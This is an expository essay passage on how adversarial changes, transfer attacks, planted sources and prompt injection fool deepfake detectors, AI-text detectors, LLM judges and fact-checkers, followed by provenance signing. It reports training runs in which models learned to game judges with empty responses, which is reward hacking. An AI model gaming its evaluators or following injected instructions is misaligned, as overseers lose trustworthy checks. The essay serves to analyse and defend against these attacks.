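An attacker with full access to a detector has its code and weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Anyone can get this access if the developers have published the detector.

An attacker who can only submit pictures and see the results needs many trials to learn which changes fool the detector. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, consider such attacks often infeasible in practice because they need so many trials. The attacks are even harder against a shop's refund desk, where each trial is a claim in a customer's name. But if the shop rents its detector from a company that sells the same service to anyone, the fraudster can buy access and run the trials there.

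An attacker without access to the detector can train or download a substitute, compute the change against that, and hope that it also works on the real detector. Szegedy and colleagues found this effect, called transfer, in their first experiments. Alterations computed for one small network made another misread 20.3% of its digits, while random noise that was 50% stronger caused no errors in the second network.

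Transfer happens because models trained on the same task with similar data tend to rely on similar cues. It is the most important case for the shop because the fraudster will probably never see the shop's detector.

### Fakes that pass and genuine items that fail

An attacker can push a detector's score in either direction. The calculation that lowers a fake's score from 73% to 27% can, with its signs reversed, raise a genuine photograph's score from 27% to 73%. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording could circulate an altered copy that detectors flag, and the person who made the recording might then be accused of fabricating it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) did the equivalent with text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, making detectors label human writing as machine-generated.

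To get an innocent person's item flagged, an attacker must get an altered copy of it to the verifier. A stranger can't normally tamper with a photograph that a customer uploads from her own phone, but tampering is easier when several people handle a file before it is checked, or when a platform judges whichever copy somebody reports. Most of the recent experiments measure only whether fakes pass, so there is much less evidence on how easily this attack could succeed.

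Fakes that pass also harm honest people indirectly. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 photographs are fake, and the shop uses the detector from the refund example, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 450 fakes and 95 genuine pictures, so 83% of its flags are correct. The fraudsters then learn to get nine-tenths of those 450 fakes past it. Now it flags 45 fakes and the same 95 genuine pictures, so only 32% of its flags are correct and most of the people it flags are honest. The shop would see only that flags had become rarer, which it could mistake for a drop in fraud.

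### Attackers who adapt

By 2017 several research groups had proposed filters to catch adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of them against three attackers. One did not know that a filter existed, one knew how it worked but not its weights, and one knew everything about it.

One defence trained a digit classifier to put adversarial inputs in a category of their own. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks against the defended classifier, and all of them succeeded. On average, these attacks had to change the images only about 10% more than attacks on the classifier without the defence. Of the ten defences they tested, five gave no added protection against an attacker who knew about the defence, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably, but only on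 simple images.

Carlini and Wagner also found that an attack's success depended heavily on its loss function. Attacks that used the most obvious loss function often failed, which made a weak defence look strong. A developer who reports that attacks on a new defence failed may not have tried strong enough attacks.

Under the standard known as adaptive evaluation, the tester knows the defence and designs an attack specifically for it. Many recent results on synthetic media don't meet this standard.

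### Measured attacks on current detectors

*Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of the AADD-2025 challenge, which thirteen teams entered. The teams had to alter synthetic images so that four detectors would accept them as real. They could examine two of the detectors, but the organisers withheld the other two until the final scoring. Each time an image fooled a detector, the team earned up to one point, with less for images it had visibly changed.

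*Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came third. The team's altered images fooled the two disclosed detectors 98.6% and 98.0% of the time, but the two withheld ones only 3.2% and 3.8% of the time, although the team had trained a substitute with the same architecture as one of the withheld detectors. Göller and colleagues suggest that the organisers' version was trained on partly different real photographs, and that the other withheld detector analysed frequencies instead of colours.

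With 1,403 images and four detectors, a perfect entry would have scored 5,612. The top three scored between 2,679 and 2,740, a little under half. Battiato and colleagues credit the first two teams with better transfer, but the scores don't show how much better, because a team could gain points by fooling more detectors or altering its images less. The challenge used no genuine photographs as targets and no commercial products, so its results don't measure false accusations and provide little evidence about any particular service.

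Transfer was more successful in a 2026 competition. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) computed changes against 12 detectors at once. The resulting faces evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and other participants' detectors 57.6% of the time.

Serrano and colleagues measured transfer more systematically in the DUMB benchmark. They trained five detectors of manipulated faces on the FaceForensics++ dataset and allowed each attack to change a pixel value by up to 9 on a 0–255 scale. The strongest attack, which changes the image in several small steps instead of one, succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had full access to the detector. Its success rate fell to 89.8% when the attacker used a different architecture from the detector's, and to 66.7% when the faces also came from another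 dataset, Celeb-DF-V2.

The 66.7% success rate probably includes some ordinary detector errors, because the benchmark counts every attacked image that ends up with the wrong label. Even before any attack, the detectors were weaker on the second dataset, with an average AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.95 on the first. The attackers' substitute models had also been trained on FaceForensics++, like the detectors under attack. An attacker who did not know what data the defender used might do worse, as Göller's team did.

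*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) tested 12 detectors on five datasets. Six of the detectors process the raw recording, and six use a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's frequencies change over time. Without an attack, the average AUC was 0.75 for the raw-recording detectors and 0.86 for the spectrogram detectors. The strongest attack reduced these to 0.09 and 0.35. An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector scores synthetic speech as more authentic than genuine speech more often than not.

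Cruder methods that need no knowledge of the detector also worked. Added noise alone brought the averages to 0.52 and 0.48, about the same as guessing. But some of the settings were extreme, such as pitch shifts of a full octave, which a listener would surely notice. Uddin and colleagues checked sound quality only at milder settings, and used computed measures instead of listeners. Their results show that the detectors are fragile, but not that every successful attack would convince a person on a phone call.

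### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the most common defence, adds attacked items with their correct labels to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on their digit classifier, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions, because the noise was not aimed at the classifier's weaknesses.

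Serrano and colleagues compared eleven ways of retraining deepfake detectors to resist adversarial inputs. The next table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the original detectors and three of the retrained versions, averaged over three attack methods and five detectors.

| Attacker's substitute and test images | No adversarial training | Trained on the one-step attack | Trained on all three attacks | Trained on all three attacks, made with all five detectors |
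|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, FaceForensics++ | 85.7% | 31.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Different architecture, FaceForensics++ | 68.7% | 37.1% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Same architecture, Celeb-DF-V2 | 53.0% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| Different architecture, Celeb-DF-V2 | 55.8% | 66.0% | 60.8% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training worked very well on images like those in the training data, and training on a wider variety of attacks generally helped. On the other dataset, Celeb-DF-V2, all three versions in the table did worse than detectors with no adversarial training. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of particular attacks on particular data. A few other versions of adversarial training did slightly better than detectors without it, but even against the best of these, attacks on Celeb-DF-V2 succeeded 47.5% of the time on average.

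Retraining did little harm to accuracy on unattacked images. The average AUC stayed above 0.94 on FaceForensics++ and rose slightly on Celeb-DF-V2. A developer who tested only unattacked images would see no sign that the detector had become easier to fool.

Even the 1.1% is less reassuring than it looks, because Serrano and colleagues computed their attacks against the original detectors and then tried them on the retrained ones. The result applies to an attacker who does not know about the retraining, and Carlini and Wagner defeated some defences that had also stopped such attackers. The detailed results also suggest that retraining gives limited protection. Detectors trained on the one-step attack resisted it almost perfectly, but the several-step attack still succeeded more than half of the time against four of the five.

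Adversarial training also recovered much of the performance that audio detectors lost under attack. Uddin and colleagues retrained four of their best detectors, which then averaged AUCs of 0.76 (raw audio) and 0.83 (spectrograms) under attack. The same four had averaged about 0.81 and 0.89 with no attack. But the training and the tests used the same families of attack, so these figures don't show how the detectors would handle a new family.

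### Statistics that attacks leave unchanged

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026), accepted at USENIX Security, proposes a defence that needs no attacked images for training. It responds to an attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024. That attack adjusts the image generator until its pictures fool a substitute detector, so it adds no noise to finished pictures.

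Shahjahan and colleagues first tested seven recent detectors on a set of such pictures. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 81.9%, and four were within five percentage points of guessing. One of those four, FIRE, had achieved 100% on a standard dataset.

The proposed defence examines how the strengths of an image's frequencies are distributed. An attacker can shift the average and spread of these strengths into the range of real photographs, but Shahjahan and colleagues argue that existing attacks leave kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, largely unchanged. Generators that enlarge an image in stages leave regular patterns between pixels, which appear as unusually strong spikes at certain frequencies. The defence adds kurtosis and related statistics to an existing detector. D³, the best of the seven detectors, already compares each picture with a copy cut into shuffled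 pieces, which makes it less reliant on what the scene shows. For D³, the defence also rotates those pieces and adds an analysis of the image's noise.

The accuracy of D³ on the attacked pictures rose from 81.9% to 97.15%, but it is not clear how much of that gain is resistance to attack. The original D³ scored only 80.8% on ordinary pictures made with the same editing system, StyleCLIP, so the attack hardly seems to have affected it. Unlike the improved version, it had not trained on ordinary StyleCLIP pictures, so its difficulty was probably with unfamiliar images. Versions that used simpler statistics instead of kurtosis scored between 79% and 85%, which suggests that kurtosis contributed, if those versions had the same training data.

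The results for five older detectors are easier to interpret, because both the original and improved versions were trained on StyleCLIP pictures. One of them, DCT, originally lost 53% to 88% of its sensitivity under attack, depending on the substitute the attacker used. With the added statistics, it lost 10% to 28%. Another, Patch-Forensics, improved much less and still lost 23% to 59%.

In what they call a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the kurtosis test and adjusts for it. The improved DCT detector lost about 30% of its sensitivity, slightly more than it lost to any of the unadapted attacks but far less than the original detector lost. An attacker's first formula often fails, so a determined attacker could probably cause a larger loss.

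### Ensembles, purification and secrecy

An ensemble forces an attacker to fool several detectors at once. In the AADD-2025 challenge, running one disclosed and one withheld detector, and acting on a flag from either, would have caught at least 96% of the images from Göller's team. But the attack by Kim, Kim and Woo shows that an attacker can target many detectors together. Acting on any flag also combines the detectors' false positives. The same team's entry in the detection half of the competition used the higher of two detectors' scores. It was 99.4% accurate on the baseline deepfakes but often flagged real images. The ensemble in *Fusion Under Component Failure* had the same weakness.

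Purification means processing an item before detection, for example by smoothing it slightly, to try to erase any adversarial change. It can also erase the traces that reveal a synthetic image, as JPEG compression did for the detector NPR in *TextRich*.

The ImageCLEF entrants, Kim and colleagues, used smoothing as a warning signal instead. They measured how far a detector's logit moved when they smoothed an image, on the theory that smoothing removes fragile adversarial changes and so shifts the score noticeably. The size of the shift separated adversarial from ordinary images with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on how the team made the adversarial images. The signal collapsed when the images had a JPEG quality of 70, which is within the normal range for web images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing could also account for it when computing the adversarial change, much as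 Carlini and Wagner did with the filters they defeated.

Secrecy protects some detectors much better than others. Göller's attack almost never transferred to detectors that the team had not seen, while the strongest attack in the DUMB benchmark transferred to other architectures nine times out of ten. Training data probably explains the difference. All five detectors in DUMB had learned from the same dataset, whereas the withheld detectors in AADD-2025 had partly different data and, in one case, a different type of input. A secret detector is therefore well protected only if it differs from anything that the attacker can obtain or imitate. A company that adapts a popular public model and keeps its weights private may get much less protection than it expects. It also can't easily measure that protection, because a transfer attack leaves no trace in its systems until the finished fake arrives.

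### Certified robustness

A new attack may defeat any of the defences described so far. Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a verdict. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The verifier makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and adopts the majority verdict. If an attacker shifts the original picture slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new versions still overlap heavily, so the share of votes can't change abruptly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the majority verdict. For a choice between two labels, no change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the verdict, where

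R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. In practice, the verifier estimates p from a finite number of copies and uses a cautious lower value, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

A certified radius of 0.32 is very small. The attack on the linear detector changed 10,000 input values by 0.01 each, for a total length of 1 (0.01 × √10,000), about three times that radius. Changing every pixel value in a 256-by-256 colour picture by the 9 steps that the DUMB benchmark allowed would give a length of about 15.6. More noise gives a larger radius as long as the copies still agree, but it also hides the faint traces that detectors need.

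The guarantee has two further limits when applied to evidence. It covers only changes to a given picture, so it does not protect against a fraudster who generates a different one. It also guarantees only that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph, the certificate shows only that small changes to the photograph would not change the verdict.

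### A ceiling for text detectors

Sadasivan and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite side and derived a limit on how good any detector of machine-written text can be. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are indistinguishable and 1 if they never produce the same text. The bound is

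AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

By the definition of total variation distance (TV), the share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Sensitivity therefore can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, so these limits cap it at 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

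If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine-written text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its sensitivity can be at most 21%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is at most 21. If 5% of submitted statements are machine-written, only slightly more than half of the flags would be correct, even for a detector that reaches this limit.

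The argument applies to every detector, including those not yet invented. But it doesn't establish that TV is as low as 0.2 for any actual pair of sources, and at a TV of 0.9 the ceiling is 0.995, which is barely a limit. Sadasivan and colleagues expect the distance to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, and an attacker can reduce it further by rewording the output. How far it has shrunk for a particular model, language and kind of document has to be measured, because the formula can't determine it.

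Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the maximum AUC rises quickly when a detector can examine several samples from the same source. If a phrase appears in 60% of a model's messages and 40% of people's messages, and the messages differ in no other way, the TV is 0.2. A detector that looks for the phrase in a single message has an AUC of 0.60. Counting the phrase across 25 messages from one account raises the AUC to about 0.93, and counting it across 100 raises it above 0.99.

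Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how much text the verifier has. A platform reviewing an account with hundreds of posts may be able to identify it as machine-written even if no single post is enough to do so, but an insurer with one short witness statement can't. The calculation assumes that the posts are independent and all come from one source. If the account's owner writes half of them, the difference in the example falls from 20 percentage points to 10, and the platform needs roughly four times as many posts to reach the same AUC.

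## When one model checks what another has produced

A detector judges whether an item is synthetic. Many organisations also need to check whether an item's claims are true or well supported. A language model can assess this for a repair invoice, a fault report or a witness statement without being told who or what wrote it. But the text may also be AI-generated, and somebody may have chosen it because it gets past verifiers of this kind.

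### How a language model reaches a verdict

The simplest version is a language-model judge, which grades answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that receives a question, a correct reference answer and the response to grade in a single prompt, and outputs YES or NO. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so its verdict is a likely continuation of everything in the prompt. The model can give that verdict without first comparing the response with the reference answer.

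An insurer assessing a burst-pipe claim has no reference answer to check it against. It might give a model the policy, the claimant's statement and a plumber's invoice, and ask whether these documents support the claim. The model then has to rely on what it learned in training about how pipes burst and what plumbers charge.

Automated fact-checkers also search for evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tests a design in which one model converts the claim and every sentence in a document collection into vectors (lists of numbers), so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system retrieves the sentences whose vectors are closest to the claim's, and a second model reads them with the claim and chooses a label such as "true" or "false".

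More recent fact-checkers split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. One of the smaller questions is where the story first appeared, and the search leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website.

### Empty answers and planted sources

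A judge can accept a response that only looks like the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues gave judges ten responses with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. The questions came from five benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general knowledge. The judges had the correct answer in the prompt, so every acceptance was a mistake.

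| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models are no longer current, and a simple rule could reject blank responses before any model read them. The result still matters because the judges were otherwise good. GPT-4o graded 94% of ordinary responses correctly on a public test of judges. A high score on ordinary responses therefore doesn't show how a judge handles responses that no honest person would submit.

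Including the question in the judge's prompt seems to cause part of the problem. When Zhao and colleagues removed it and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses to school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on such judges, traces one weakness to judges that solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. That would fit the arithmetic result. Removing the question helped much less on general reasoning questions, where acceptance fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Insurers can't use this remedy, because the question of what happened can't be removed from a claim.

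Fabricated support is harder to filter out than an empty response because it has content. A fact-checker that searches the open web may retrieve pages written by an attacker. Planted pages that only repeat a false claim work poorly against a system that splits each claim into smaller questions, because they don't answer those questions. In the Connery example, the search would still find the satirical website. He et al. therefore designed an attack that predicts the smaller questions and plants a false answer to each.

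Qazi and colleagues tested their attack on two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, using claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Its success rate was 8.9% to 21.2% higher than that of an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG, and it needed at most an eighth as many planted texts to do equally well. These figures compare two attacks, so they don't show how often either would fool a fact-checking system in ordinary use. The researchers also placed the false texts directly in the collection that the systems searched, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them there. That may not be very hard, since earlier research they cite found that an attacker could insert material into widely used collections, including copies of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

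The attack worked better when it used the explanations the fact-checkers publish with their verdicts, because these show which evidence mattered most. Using the explanations raised the success rate by up to 12.4% when the attacker could plant only a few texts. An insurer that explains each refusal in detail could help fraudsters in the same way, but an honest claimant needs the explanation to correct a mistake.

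Planted text can also harm a verifier during training. Qazi and colleagues had a language model write five fluent, false sentences about each training claim, some of which cited invented audits or reports. These sentences made up 3.1% of one document collection and 7.4% of another. In the worst case, on a task with six possible labels, the verifier's F1 score (which is 1 if every label is right) fell from 0.28 to 0.15. On a task with three labels, the score fell by between 1% and 15%. The evidence in the final test was clean, so the experiment measured the effect of training on planted evidence, not what happens when a verifier reads a false document while checking a claim.

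Whether a model detects a false source depends partly on its task. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) assembled 5,933 pieces of misleading information to test research agents, which search for sources and write reports. Language models had consistently classified every piece as misleading when asked to check it, yet agents still adopted some of the false conclusions they encountered during research. *ScamWorld* (2026), which tests agents on reconstructed scam websites, includes an investment site that promises an 8,000% return and shows a fabricated endorsement by Elon Musk. Five of six models made the investment. After the researchers added a one-sentence warning, one model stopped at its first step and cited both the return and the endorsement as suspicious. This result comes from a single website, but it is consistent with the first study. An insurer would probably learn more by asking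 a model what is wrong with a claim file than by asking it to process the claim.

### Instructions hidden in evidence

A language model receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's documents as one sequence of text. The insurer can label the documents as evidence, but the model processes the label and the documents in the same way, and may follow an instruction in a document as if the insurer had written it. Putting such an instruction in a document is called prompt injection. Unlike a planted false source, the instruction doesn't have to be about the claim.

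*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes JudgeDeceiver as the first attack on language-model judges to find such text by optimisation, much as other attackers compute changes to pixels. The review also covers a cruder weakness, which involves adding extra characters inside words. Models read text in short chunks called tokens, and the added characters change how a word divides into tokens, so a judge may miss harmful content it would normally recognise.

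He et al. consider prompt injection a limited threat to fact-checkers that search for their own evidence. The search rarely retrieves an instruction to the model, because it doesn't resemble evidence about the claim. Rewording documents before the model reads them also helps. The first protection doesn't apply to an insurance file or a fault report, because the verifier reads everything the person submits. Rewording might still help, but the insurer would probably use another language model to do it, and that model would have to read the same hidden instruction.

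The harm also depends on what the verifier can do. A successful injection loses the money if the verifier can issue payments, but if it can only recommend them, other checks may catch the bad recommendation.

### Shared errors and self-preference

A judge with no reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept a false answer that it would have given itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

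Suppose a generator produces 100 false answers, and the judge would get 50 of the same questions wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the judge approves about 30 of the false answers. If both chose their wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17.

Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, but so were accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. When the team used the most accurate models as judges, each judge overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones. Such underrating could hurt an honest claimant whose plumber gives a correct explanation that the model would not have reached.

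Researchers had already found that judges favour their own output, which is called self-preference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity builds on an older one:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gave to each option.

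Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is justified, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. But after controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

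Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Both studies used exam questions, which have one correct answer, so the size of the effect on claim files is uncertain. However, the four models that judged the SLED-1400 photographs also made many of the same mistakes, so shared errors are not confined to exams.

### Selection against the verifier

Suppose that the insurer's verifier is very good and accepts only 1% of false statements. A fraudster who submits one statement has a 1% chance of success. If n attempts are independent, and each has a probability p of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

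1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not quite independent. A hundred versions of one implausible story may all fail for the same reason, which lowers the fraudster's chances, but a fraudster who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

Repeated attempts also make acceptance weaker evidence that a claimant is honest. Consider a verifier that accepts 90% of honest statements and 1% of false ones. If 1,000 honest and 1,000 dishonest claimants each submit one statement, it accepts 900 honest statements and 10 false ones, so about 99% of the accepted statements are honest. If each dishonest claimant can make up to 100 attempts, about 634 of them succeed, and only 59% of the successful claimants are honest, even though the verifier's error rates are the same.

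Training can do the same thing without anybody intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more common. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty responses when one of these training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only opening phrases with no solution after them, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently rewarded them.

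A model can fool a judge that is much more capable than it is. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges that reason before they give a score. With enough training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, found patterns that fooled the much stronger judges gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

A fraudster can also test fake evidence in private, much as attackers do in the transfer attacks on image detectors. He could generate 100 versions of a witness statement, score them with a publicly available model and submit only the highest-scoring one. Because models share errors, that statement would be more likely than usual to pass the insurer's verifier.

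### Claims that can be rerun

AI-written vulnerability reports show why it matters whether a verifier can test a claim or only read it. The curl project, which maintains a free tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay a bounty for reports of security vulnerabilities in the tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that the project closed the bounty on 1 February. A generator could describe a non-existent flaw in convincing technical detail with almost no effort, while a maintainer had to study the report and the code to find out that it was false.

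Stenberg had first tried to discourage AI-written reports. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, he added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

AI authorship soon stopped being a useful warning sign. By April, almost every report involved AI, and Stenberg wrote that junk reports were no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same as in 2024 or slightly better, although reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), he put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day.

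Many of the newer reports include a reproducer (a short program or series of steps that triggers the fault), which maintainers can run as an independent test. Neither a hidden instruction nor a false belief shared by two models can make a reproducer trigger a fault that doesn't exist. Even if someone tries 100 reproducers before one works, that one still demonstrates a real fault.

But a reproducer doesn't show whether a fault matters. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, mostly with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another of Stenberg's posts, reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. The suggested fix for that last one would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The maintainers also downgraded one of the five vulnerabilities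 from medium to low severity. So 41 reports identified a real problem, but only four were right about how serious it was. Stenberg also complains of AI-generated reports about combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Something does go wrong in these cases, but the maintainers still have to decide whether it could harm anyone.

The curl case doesn't prove that reproducers ended the junk reports, because the bounty closed, AI models improved and the project changed its reporting platform twice, all within a few months. Easier checking also hasn't reduced the workload. By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, each of which needed a fix. That was many more than the 50 or so that Stenberg had predicted in April.

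### How far the remedies work

A defender of automated checking could reply that all these failures can be fixed with stronger or more varied verifiers, limits on retries, and tests that a computer can run. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

Size alone does not reliably protect a judge model from accepting empty responses. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters (internal weights) combined good judgement with a low rate of accepting such responses, but the rate rose again in the models with 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the 72-billion model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

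Specialised training worked much better. An earlier team had trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 graded answers, which reduced its acceptance of empty responses to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong, and the rate fell to 0.1% with almost no loss of agreement with human graders (0.90, compared with 0.91, where 1 is perfect). They kept the ten test responses out of the training data, but these used the same general kind of trick as the added examples, so the result doesn't show how the judge would perform against a generator trained to fool it.

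Filters for planted evidence have a similar limit. Qazi and colleagues found that RAGDefender, a filter with a reported accuracy of 94% against older attacks, caught only 27% to 38% of their fluent false sentences. Their own filter, GLAD, caught 70% to 86%. It examines 20 retrieved sentences and discards the 10 least like the others in meaning and vocabulary. Discarding 10 at random would catch half of the planted sentences on average, so GLAD's improvement over chance is smaller than it looks. GLAD also assumes that most of the retrieved sentences are genuine, so an attacker who planted most of them could make the genuine ones look like the outliers.

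Using several verifiers helps to the extent that their errors differ. If two verifiers each accept 1% of false statements and their errors are independent, 0.01% of false statements pass both, and a fraudster who tries 100 has a 1% chance of getting at least one through. If the second verifier instead accepts 60% of the false statements that the first accepts, 0.6% pass both, and the fraudster's chance rises to 45%. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, which suggests that this problem could get worse as models improve.

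Limiting retries looks more promising. With a 1% acceptance rate, a limit of five attempts reduces the fraudster's chance from 63% to about 5%. But the limit has to apply to a person rather than an account, and curl's experience with bans shows how easily people can open new accounts. An insurer that verifies its customers' identities can enforce a limit more easily than a website with free registration, though it can't limit attempts that a fraudster makes privately on another model. A strict limit also penalises honest people who need to correct a mistake.

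Tests that a computer can run offer the best protection where they exist, but they can be too rigid. On the public test of judges, a program that compares mathematical answers by fixed rules was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. Most evidence about past events also can't be checked by running something again. The insurer can't recreate the claimant's burst pipe to see whether the kitchen floods, so it has to find some other independent test, such as an inspection of the floor.

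## Signed records and watermarks as an alternative to detection

An insurer can't recreate a burst pipe to check a photograph of it, but when a camera or program creates a file, it can also record how it did so. A verifier can then check that record instead of judging whether the photograph looks synthetic.

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The group calls its provenance record a Content Credential, or manifest. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to produce one, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

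### How a Content Credential works

Suppose the customer with the smashed mug has a phone that supports the standard. C2PA (2025) explains the following process in a guide to common questions.

1. The phone computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes.
2. The phone's software writes statements about the photograph, called assertions. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created", and the hash, which ties the record to this particular file. Others can give the time, the place or the camera model.
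3. The software links the assertions together in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority connects the key to the signer. The phone can also obtain a time stamp from a trusted outside service.
4. If the customer crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor makes a new record when she exports the file. This has its own hash and signature, mentions the crop and lists the original photograph as its "parent".
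5. The shop's checker computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It then tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, and looks for the authority that issued the certificate on C2PA's trust list. It can also check the time stamp and whether the authority has revoked (cancelled) the certificate.

If somebody alters the picture without making a new record, the hashes no longer match. If somebody alters the assertions, the signature fails.

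### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed these statements about this file, and that the signed parts have not changed since. It doesn't prove that the statements are correct. According to C2PA's guide, a checker can establish that a record is well formed, intact and from a trusted signer, but not that it is "true".

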